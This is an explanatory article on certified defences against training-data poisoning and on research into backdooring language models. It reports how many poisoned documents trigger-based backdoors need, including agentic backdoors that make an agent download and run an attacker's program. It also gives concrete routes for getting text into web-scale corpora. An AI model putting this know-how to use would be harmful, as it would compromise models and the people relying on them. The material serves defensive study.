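# Security guarantees from controlling the influence of training data

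## What a guarantee based on training data says

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. These examples are its training data, and a single example, such as a labelled image, a document or a pair of answers ranked by a person, is called a record. Developers gather records from the web, customers and suppliers, and seldom write or even read all of them. Some records may therefore come from people who want the model to misbehave, and others may contain private facts that the model later discloses. A proven limit on how much a small number of records can change the model can address both dangers, because it may imply that a particular attack cannot succeed, whatever method the attacker uses.

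Such proofs are uncommon in machine learning security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that many defences are empirical, adopted because they seem to work, and that a new attack technique may defeat them.

### How one record reaches every output

A model is a function $f(x,\theta)$ that takes an input $x$, such as a picture, and returns an output, such as a label. The output also depends on the model's weights $\theta$, a long list of adjustable numbers. Training searches for good weights using a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on one record. *SoK*, a survey of machine learning governance by Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues (2021), gives cross-entropy as a common loss for models that choose between labels. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm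 of the probability that the model assigns to the record's label, so it is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of $b$ records, $z_1$ to $z_b$, and computes, for each of them, the gradient of its loss, which is the direction in which a change of weights would raise that loss fastest. It averages the gradients and moves the weights the opposite way:

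$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} \nabla \mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta_{t-1})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta)$ is the loss on record $z_i$ under the weights $\theta$, $g_t$ is the average gradient at step $t$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ scales the step. The gradient has a component for every weight, so a single record can shift all of them at once. The next step computes the other records' gradients at the shifted weights, so a record's effect continues through steps that don't use it. Every prediction uses the final weights, so an altered record can affect all of them. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with attacks that alter an input to a finished model, which leave the model unchanged.

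Training-data influence is the difference a record makes, and the direct way to measure it is to train twice, with the record and without it. For a record $z_i$ in a dataset $D$ and a test example $z$, the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) defines leave-one-out influence as

$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z) = \mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{D\setminus z_i}) - \mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{D})$$

where $\theta_D$ are the final weights after training on all of $D$ and $\theta_{D\setminus z_i}$ the final weights after training without $z_i$. A positive value means that the record had been helping. Measuring every record in a set of $n$ takes $n+1$ training runs.

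Even then the number is hard to measure precisely, because training also depends on random starting weights and the random order of the records. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) on GPT2-small, a small language model, removed 50 training sequences one at a time and repeated this under 50 random seeds, with the runs for each seed sharing their starting weights and data order. Including the runs on the full data, this took 2,550 trainings for a training set of only 1,024 sequences. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small network on data about concrete and found that results varied so much between seeds, and so little between one removed record and another, that predicted and measured effects hardly correlated. The signal appeared only after averaging over a very large number of runs.

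So a typical record has very little influence, but that doesn't help against an attacker, who will not choose typical records. *Integrated Influence* (2025) also points out that leaving a record out removes only the information that it alone contributed, while whatever it shares with similar records stays in the model. If a secret appears in two documents, removing either one changes nothing, so each document appears to have no influence. Adding up records' separate influences therefore doesn't bound their combined influence, and a security guarantee has to bound it for the worst group of records.

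### The general form

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, put such a guarantee in one line. Let $M$ be the training procedure, $\mathcal{T}(D)$ the set of datasets that the attacker could produce from $D$, and $P$ the property that the developer wants. Then

$$\forall D' \in \mathcal{T}(D): \quad P\big(M(D')\big)$$

For every dataset $D'$ in the set, the model trained on $D'$ has property $P$. Equivalently, the worst-case damage that any $D'$ in the set can cause, according to a chosen measure $J$, is below a chosen limit.

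Such a guarantee is hard to prove because it must hold for every $D'$. A set of 100 records with two possible labels allows more than 79 million ways to flip five labels or fewer, and checking each one would require its own training run. If the attacker can substitute pictures he made himself, there are too many possible datasets to list in practice. A guarantee therefore depends on some structure in $M$ that lets a person reason about all the $D'$ together.

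We can do this by hand for a toy spam filter. When a message contains the word "invoice", the filter counts the training messages that contain that word and gives the majority label, with a tie counting as spam. Suppose 80 of these training messages are labeled legitimate and 21 are labeled spam. The filter then labels a new message containing "invoice" as legitimate. Let $\mathcal{T}(D)$ be all the datasets that differ from $D$ in at most 29 labels. The worst an attacker can do is change 29 legitimate labels to spam, which leaves 51 against 50, so the prediction doesn't change. A thirtieth flip makes it 50 against 51 and changes the prediction to spam. The largest poisoning budget for which a certificate holds is called the certified radius, which here is 29 flips.

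### Integrity, confidentiality and removal

In a data poisoning attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, an attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying records. The 29-flip certificate establishes integrity against poisoning, where $P$ is "the prediction on this input is the same as the one from $D$". The developer has only the dataset that exists after any attack, not the clean one, so the certificate must cover the changes that would undo the attack. For replacements this makes no difference, since undoing a replacement is itself a replacement. But a developer who fears ten inserted records needs a certificate for ten deletions.

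Confidentiality concerns an attacker who observes without changing anything. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in the training set. Membership alone may be revealing, for example if the set consists of patients with one disease. Chandrasekaran and colleagues recount that early attacks used confidential information from the model, while later ones needed only the predicted label. Here $\mathcal{T}(D)$ contains the datasets that differ from $D$ in one record, and $P$ is the property that the attacker cannot tell from the outputs which of them the developer used.

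A confidentiality guarantee must cover every output the attacker can see. The toy filter gives the same label with or without any one of its 101 messages, so an attacker learns nothing about any single message from the label. But suppose the filter also displays the share of legitimate votes. With a certain legitimate message in the data, the share is 80 out of 101, or 79.2%, and without it 79 out of 100, or 79.0%. Anyone who knows the other hundred messages can then tell whether that message was in the data. The guarantee must also hold for any dataset the developer might have started from, because the dataset is what the attacker is trying to learn, and in some datasets the vote is so close that one message does flip the label. Training procedures usually meet these requirements by adding randomness. Differential privacy, the standard guarantee of this kind, limits how much one record can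 change the probability of any outcome.

Removal comes up when a person asks a developer to delete a record, as the European Union's data protection law allows. Unlearning is the attempt to take the record's influence out of a trained model. Sosnin and colleagues distinguish exact unlearning, which must produce the same model as retraining without the record, from approximate unlearning, which must produce a statistically close one. They object that existing certificates mostly bound a distance between weights, which does not directly guarantee anything about predictions. Their own approach lets $\mathcal{T}(D)$ be the set of all datasets obtained by removing up to $n$ records from $D$, and certifies the prediction itself. When this succeeds for an input, the existing model already gives the answer it would give if it had never seen the removed records. The toy filter passes this test for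 up to 58 deletions. The weights still carry traces of the records, so someone who needs the data erased for legal reasons gets only a guarantee about the model's behaviour.

### What the attacker can change, see and want

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker can change, see and want. It fixes $\mathcal{T}(D)$, and a certificate is worth nothing against an attacker who steps outside it. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, describe what the attacker can change by a vector of four numbers,

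$$\rho = (m_p,\ \varepsilon_f,\ \varepsilon_l,\ \varepsilon_{te})$$

which are the number of training records he corrupts, the distance by which he may move the features of each (the pixels of an image, for instance), the distance by which he may move its label, and the distance by which he may move the test input.

The poisoning budget $m_p$ is a number of records, though researchers often report it as a percentage of the training set. The same percentage can imply very different attackers. One per cent of a 60,000-record set is 600 records, which one determined person could supply, while one per cent of a billion-record set is ten million.

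Whether an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces records matters as much as how many records are affected. Rose and Oprea's attacker can only replace records. In the toy filter, a replacement can turn a legitimate vote into a spam vote, so 30 replacements are enough to change the label, whereas an attacker who can only insert spam-labelled messages needs 59. Someone who publishes a web page hoping a crawler will collect it is inserting a record, so a certificate for replacements does not cover that attack without further argument. Both papers by Sosnin and his colleagues also assume that each replacement takes the same place in the training order as the record it replaces.

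The limits $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_l$ determine whether an attacker can write anything or only make small changes to existing data. When $\varepsilon_l = 0$, the attacker can alter features but not labels, which is called a clean-label attack. Vassilev and colleagues give malware detection as a realistic case, since attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform while antivirus signatures supply the labels. When $\varepsilon_f = 0$, the attacker can only flip labels. A tight limit on features allows a larger certified radius, but the benefit shrinks quickly as the limit loosens. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Rose and Oprea obtained a substantially larger radius when each corrupted image could move by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, but at a distance of 2 the result was nearly the same as with no limit. An attacker who uploads his own pictures has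 no reason to keep within either distance.

A non-zero $\varepsilon_{te}$ accounts for backdoor attacks, in which the poisoned model behaves normally until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The earliest example in the taxonomy is BadNets, from 2017, in which Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some of the training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then misclassified images that bore it. Such an attacker must alter both the training data and the test input. A certificate with $\varepsilon_{te}=0$ is still of some use, because a developer can compute it for the patched image to prove that the poisoned and clean models agree on that image. Proving that the patched image gets the same label as the unpatched one requires a certificate with $\varepsilon_{te}>0$.

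These limits trade off against one another. A prediction may hold under many small changes or a few large ones, so Rose and Oprea define a robustness region, the set of all vectors $\rho$ under which the prediction stays the same. The familiar certified radius describes a one-dimensional slice of that region, with the other three numbers held fixed.

$P$ reflects the attacker's aim. Untargeted poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues did this to a spam filter by adding spam full of words from ordinary mail to its training data, which made it reject legitimate messages. Targeted poisoning changes the results only on a few chosen inputs, so a developer who watches overall accuracy will probably miss it. A certificate for one prediction covers every aim that involves changing that prediction. Adding up such certificates over a test set is too pessimistic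 for untargeted attacks, because it lets the attacker pick a different poisoned dataset for each test input, when he must use the same one for all of them. The exact method of Sosnin and colleagues avoids this by computing the maximum number of test errors that a single poisoned dataset can cause.

What the attacker knows hardly matters to a proof. White-box attackers know the data, the architecture and the training settings, while black-box attackers can at most query the model, and gray-box attackers fall in between. A statement about every $D'$ in $\mathcal{T}(D)$ holds even against an attacker who finds the worst $D'$ by luck, so certificates generally assume a white-box attacker, which doesn't weaken the guarantee. Knowledge matters much more in tests, where the people running the attack can only use what they know.

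### Certificates, exact answers and tests

A method is sound if it declares a property true only when it is true, and complete if it confirms the property whenever it is true. Most certificates are sound and incomplete. Somebody who analysed the toy filter carelessly might reason that one flipped label cannot shift the margin between the two sides by more than three votes. That is correct, as the real figure is two. With a margin of 59 votes it yields a certificate for 19 flips, which is valid and falls ten short of the truth. (Usage varies: in *Abstract Gradient Training* "certification" means the sound but incomplete kind and "verification" the complete kind, while the 2026 paper calls its complete method exact certification.)

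A successful attack gives a lower bound on how bad the worst case is, and a certificate gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the worst case is known exactly. Sosnin and colleagues write the permitted changes to the data, every step of gradient descent and the final test as a single optimisation problem, then give it to a commercial solver. Any solution that satisfies the constraints is a working attack, and any upper bound the solver proves while running is a certificate.

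The exact method is limited to small problems. On a synthetic set of 100 two-dimensional training points, with a linear model on nine features and an hour of computing per problem, the solver found the exact answer for up to five flipped labels. With six or more, it ran out of time but still gave a valid bound. Sosnin and colleagues found that the earlier incomplete methods certified no accuracy in any setting they tried, and attributed this to the small datasets. The exact method showed that some of those predictions did withstand every permitted attack, so part of this failure came from loose bounds. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that an attack exists.

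Tests against known attacks give only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, and defences supported only by such tests have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues note that Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. Those defences dealt with altered test inputs rather than poisoned training data, but in both settings, surviving known attacks doesn't show that a defence will survive new ones. A sound certificate also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay inside $\mathcal{T}(D)$.

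A guarantee may be sound only with high probability. Rose and Oprea certify the majority prediction of many models trained on randomly altered copies of the data. Nobody can train on all possible copies, so they estimate the majority from a sample of 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs. They set the chance of error in that estimate at one in a thousand.

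### A constant prediction can be wrong

Suppose that the new message in the toy example was a fraudster's invoice. The filter wrongly labels it legitimate, but the certificate for 29 flips is still valid, so even a clerk who corrects 29 wrong labels in the training data cannot change the answer. Rose and Oprea call a predictor robust at an input if the prediction stays the same under every permitted corruption, whether or not that prediction is correct.

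Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is correct and provably stays the same under changes to the training data within a stated budget. Unlike a certified radius, which applies to a single prediction, certified accuracy describes a whole test set at one budget, and it never rises as the budget grows.

A certified accuracy is best judged against what a program could achieve without learning from the data. On a version of MNIST that keeps only the digits 1 and 7, Rose and Oprea report a certified accuracy above 45% against an attacker who can slightly alter the test image and 2% of the training images. This is a large improvement on an earlier method, which adds noise to the whole training set without first drawing a random sample from it and whose certified accuracy falls to zero once the attacker controls more than 0.5% of the training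 set. But a program that ignored its training data and labelled every picture "1" would be right about half the time, and no amount of poisoning would change that.

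## How much poisoned data an attack needs

A certificate that covers 29 altered records gives little protection against an attacker who can easily supply 300. The certified radius a defender needs depends on how many poisoned records an attack requires and how many an attacker can get into the training set. Researchers have studied both questions for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Developers train these models on text that almost anyone can write. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a corpus of mostly web pages. Developers then fine-tune the resulting base model on smaller, more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions.

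Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the corpus. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed a share of 0.1%. Since developers train larger models on more text, this assumption implies that the largest models are the hardest to poison.

### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by pretraining 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Thirty-six of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The training sets therefore ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents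 at random positions.

The poisoned documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appears in the prompt and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, which is high for text that is hard to predict. They considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

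Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the largest training set, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution by clean text. But dilution seems to be weak even without this effect, because halving or doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size also made little difference.

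The researchers also tested a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. Poisoned samples were less effective when many fell into the same batch, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data.

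Fine-tuning takes even fewer. Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, through the company's public fine-tuning service. Whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. They fitted a formula to these results,

$$s = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $s$ is the success rate, $n$ the size of the fine-tuning set and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. Solving for $\beta$ shows that the number needed for a given success rate grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. According to the formula, a hundredfold increase from 1,000 to 100,000 examples costs the attacker only about five more. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could yield a different equation, so the formula is better read as a summary of the range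 they tested than as a law.

The amount of poison an attack needs may also depend on the stage of training. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measured the effect of adding gibberish and language-switching text at chosen rates, and reports that sensitivity to poison depends on model size and changes as training progresses. Souly and colleagues saw no such change when they poisoned Pythia at three points in its pretraining, but they held the learning rate fixed for that comparison.

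### What the count means for a guarantee

If the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays roughly constant as the corpus grows, adding clean data does not protect a model. It may even help the attacker, since a larger corpus draws on more sources and so has more places to insert text. A very small percentage of poisoned data can therefore be enough for an attack. If 99.999% of a corpus of 100 million documents is clean, the remaining 1,000 are poisoned, four times as many as the gibberish backdoor required.

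A useful guarantee for pretraining should therefore have a certified radius of at least 250 deletions, enough to undo the attacker's insertions, however large the corpus is. A defence that trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and takes a majority vote would need at least 501 models to achieve this, even if all the clean ones agree.

A guarantee should not assume that fewer than 250 poisoned documents are harmless. Souly and colleagues tried only three numbers of documents, with one behaviour and one kind of poison. The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 and with the one larger number they tried. A better attack might need fewer than 250, perhaps 100 or fewer.

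### Whether backdoors survive clean training

Developers fine-tune a base model before releasing it, usually on data that outsiders cannot easily alter, and this fine-tuning might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero on Pythia. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted may not have examples that work as well.

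Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour under harder conditions. They pretrained models with the Qwen3 architecture and 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. This post-training had three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checked results.

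When the trigger appears, the poisoned agent is supposed to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's web address. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One is a rare string of unusual characters, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The other is an ordinary string that could come up by itself, in this case any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. The user's own request may include it, so the attacker needs no access to the user's machine.

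The table gives the results after all three clean stages, averaged over three training runs, with the lowest and highest run in brackets.

| Parameters | Ordinary string, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary string, per try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
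| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues count 32 tries per prompt because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The per-try figures apply to a user who encounters it once. The rare-string successes were concentrated on a few prompts. If every prompt had a 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

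Clean training did not weaken the larger backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary string, the 32-try figure rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the first clean stage, and was 92.7% at the end. Hu and colleagues think the first figure is low because a base model has not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. If so, the developer's own fine-tuning makes the backdoor more effective.

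Tests without the trigger would not have alerted the developer. On a standard set of command-line requests, the poisoned agents issued the malicious command in 0.0% of samples. On the rare-string test prompts with the trigger removed, they did so in at most 0.06%. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. Command-line skill was also about the same. Models that Hu and colleagues trained without poison never issued the command, even when the trigger was present.

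These main results come from a large attack that used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the corpus. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts with the rare string on the 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run for each. The 32-try success rate was 20.0% with the full 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500, which is 0.0005% of the corpus. They attribute the higher rate at 2,500 documents than at 50,000 to noise. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so some of the backdoor survived at 2,500 documents, but it worked on only about one try in 1,400. The attack failed completely in all five runs with 250 documents, across the three model sizes.

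So this behaviour probably takes many more documents than gibberish does, although documents vary in length. Hu and colleagues used poisoned documents of about 200 tokens each, while Souly and colleagues used documents of 1,680 tokens, so 2,500 of the short ones (500,000 tokens) contain about as much text as 250 of the long ones. It is also unclear whether the number of documents needed for this behaviour stays constant as models and training sets grow. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the rare-string attack reached 20.8% on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% on a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. There was only one run for each model, so the gap could be noise, or it could be because the poison was diluted in more data.

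These experiments don't establish what would happen to a frontier model, which is orders of magnitude larger. Hu and colleagues expect such models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate rose with model size in every configuration at the 0.1% dose, but they didn't have the budget to check. They also left out the extra phase of training on high-quality text that many developers now insert between pretraining and fine-tuning. The planted command was a fixed string, so the results provide little evidence about subtler behaviour, such as inserting a different flaw into each program the agent writes. An attack counted as successful if the command appeared in the agent's output. An automated judge estimated that 98.5% of these commands for the ordinary string, and 93.7% for the rare one, would have worked as written.

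The trend with size can also go the other way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested poison that favours one company over a rival, with no trigger. At 0.1% of tokens, the poison shifted base models' preferences by about 19 percentage points at both 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. After clean fine-tuning, the smaller model kept about 40% of the shift and the larger one less than 15%. The two results don't contradict each other, because a slight bias in preferences is very different from a command tied to a trigger, but together they make it risky to extrapolate from either.

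### Whether outsiders can get text into a corpus

All these experiments started with the poison already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could put it there. Many large image collections are distributed as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has lapsed, so anyone who buys one of these domains can choose which images later users receive from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images. In a local simulation, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

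Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers train on periodic copies of the site. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a copy made before the correction keeps the bad text. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles in such a copy, though they add that bans and limits on editing would probably keep the real figure lower. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open corpus, according to Graf and colleagues, but the number of poisoned documents matters more here than the percentage, and 250 can be enough.

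Carlini and colleagues poisoned no public data, and they found no signs that anyone else had used the lapsed-domain attack in the two image collections they searched. Both weaknesses have partial remedies. The publisher of a list can add a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the picture changes, and the publishers of six of the collections now do so. However, harmless changes also break the match. Of 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. For Wikipedia, waiting a day before finalising a copy would raise the share of vandalism caught from about 50% to 90%.

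Neither remedy helps much with Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in open corpora. It has no trusted original to compare with, and nobody reviews changes to the pages. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that outsiders post in comment sections would pass from there into a training set. They examined 181,857 archived pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. When they replaced those comments with their own text in stored copies, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of these then passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplying the three gives the chance for an average page:

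$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the corpus, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The weakest surviving agent backdoor used 2,500 documents, which would take about 1.9 million pages, and the headline results used 500,000, which would take about 380 million. Graf and colleagues ruled out online advertisements because ad content does not appear in the extracted text.

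These figures are rough. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they did not measure how many comments spam protection would block, and another developer's filters could be stricter or looser than the ones they used. The 250-document threshold also comes from a different kind of poison. Souly and colleagues used long documents of mostly gibberish, which a quality filter might well reject, whereas the comments Graf and colleagues inserted were readable and averaged 37.5 words. When Graf and colleagues trained their own 1.3-billion-parameter model, even the lowest dose was about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments of that length.

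## Estimating which training records caused a behaviour

To estimate which training records caused a model to misbehave, a developer can use training data attribution methods, which score each record by its estimated influence on a chosen output. As a defence, the developer can rank the records by their influence on a suspicious output, remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain. Some defences change the last two steps. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for text summarisers that unlearns the suspicious records without retraining, while the method in *IF-GUIDE* (2025) keeps toxic records in the training set but suppresses their influence during training.

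Leave-one-out retraining takes too much compute to rank the records in a large dataset. Practical methods train the model once and use gradients to estimate how the model would have behaved without each record.

### Estimating influence from gradients

In 2017, Koh and Liang applied influence functions, an older tool from statistics, to machine learning. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give their estimate as

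$$\mathcal{I}(z_i,z) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta)$$

where $z_i$ is a training record, $z$ a test example, $n$ the number of training records and $\theta$ the final weights. $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training record and $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta)$ the gradient on the test example. The symbol $\top$ turns the test gradient on its side so that the product is a single number. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and $H^{-1}$ is its inverse.

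The formula treats the trained weights as a minimum of the training loss, where the gradients of all the records cancel out. Removing $z_i$ upsets this balance by $\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta)/n$, and the weights move to a new minimum. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives the size and direction of this move, which is much larger in directions where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply. Multiplying by the test gradient then gives the change in the test loss. When tracing an attack, the analyst labels $z$ with the model's actual output, so records that pushed the model towards a wrong answer get high positive scores.

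The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries, so methods for large models approximate it or do without it. TracIn, by Pruthi and colleagues, does without it by following the training run. Whenever a batch contains $z_i$, that record helps determine the next step, and TracIn estimates how much its share of the step lowered the test loss:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{TracIn}}(z_i,z) \approx \sum_{t:\,z_i\in B_t} \frac{\alpha_t}{b}\,\big\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta_{t-1}),\ \nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{t-1})\big\rangle$$

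Here $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $b$ is the number of records in it and $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate. The angle brackets denote the dot product of the two gradients, which is positive when they point in similar directions. In that case, a step that lowers the loss on the record also lowers the test loss. Storing the weights after every step would take too much space, so a variant called TracInCP uses a few saved checkpoints and computes the dot product for every record at each of them.

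Hammoudeh and Lowd tested these estimators on a task that should have been easy. They trained small image networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". The networks then classified every new handwritten zero as an airplane, while networks trained without the added zeros were close to chance. The added zeros clearly caused this behaviour, but no estimator consistently ranked them among the five most influential records, and influence functions ranked photographs of frogs highest.

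This happens because a record the model has learned well has a small gradient. Suppose the model gives the label of a poisoned record a probability of 0.999 and the label of a clean one 0.7. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, the gradient is proportional to one minus that probability, which is 0.001 for the poisoned record and 0.3 for the clean one. Other things being equal, the clean record scores 300 times as high. Poisoned records tend to be easy to learn, and training on one helps the model learn similar ones, so a successful attack can lower the scores of its own records. The defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* relies instead on poisoned records requiring large updates and therefore scoring unusually high. That may hold for poison that the model has not fully learned.

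Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy, which they call renormalisation, is to divide every gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. Applied to TracInCP, this gives a score they call GAS:

$$\text{GAS}(z_i,z) = \sum_{t\in T} \frac{\alpha_t}{b}\, \frac{\big\langle \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta_{t-1}),\ \nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{t-1})\big\rangle}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_i;\theta_{t-1})\|\ \|\nabla\mathcal{L}(z;\theta_{t-1})\|}$$

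where $T$ is the set of checkpoints and the double bars denote length. With renormalised scores, the five highest-ranked records were consistently handwritten zeros.

### Finding the target of an attack

The ranking starts from a suspicious output, which a developer may not have. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the GAS scores themselves to look for one. For an ordinary test input, most records have a weak influence and very few a strong one, and the scores roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who can poison only a few records needs each one to strongly influence the target, which produces an unusual cluster of very high scores. For each test input, their procedure subtracts the median from each score and divides by a measure of spread that outliers cannot easily distort. It then ranks the test inputs by their $\kappa$-th largest result, so it is likely to miss an attack that uses fewer than $\kappa$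 records.

They tested this on two backdoor attacks and two attacks that make the model mislabel one chosen, unaltered input. They scored each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). This is 1 when every item sought ranks above all others, and for a random ranking it roughly equals the share of such items. The search for targets was almost perfect on three attacks. On the fourth, a clean-label attack on images, it scored above 0.8, so the true target was usually at the top of the list.

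After it finds a target, the procedure removes the records with extreme scores and retrains the model. It repeats this until the model no longer gives the wrong answer. The table shows the results with GAS, starting from one randomly chosen target.

| Attack | Poisoned records | Attack success before | Poison removed | Clean data removed | Change in test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
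| Backdoor in spoken digits | 300 | 99.8% | 98.4% | 0.07% | 0.0 |
| Backdoor in CIFAR10 photographs | 150 | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.50% | −0.1 |
| Poison in film-review sentences | 50 | 97.9% | 99.6% | 0.02% | +0.2 |
| Clean-label poison in CIFAR10 | 50 | 77.9% | 65.1% | 0.02% | 0.0 |

Afterwards the attacks never succeeded on the chosen target, but this was guaranteed, because the procedure stops only when the target's answer has changed. Success on other inputs with the same trigger is more informative, and it fell from 100% to 4.7% for spoken digits and from 90.5% to 11.9% for photographs. These are good results, but an attacker who expects such a filter can supply more poison. If a filter removed 65% of the poisoned documents, an attacker who supplied about 720 would still have 250 left, the number that sufficed for the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues.

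### Language models

The largest model in those experiments had 125 million parameters. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested attribution on three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on ordinary instructions mixed with backdoor examples, which made the trigger work more than 99% of the time, and then tried to trace the behaviour to the records that caused it. Influence functions and TracIn both did about as well as choosing records at random. Of the 100 records each method ranked highest, 3% to 5% were poison for influence functions and 5% to 7% for TracIn, depending on the model.

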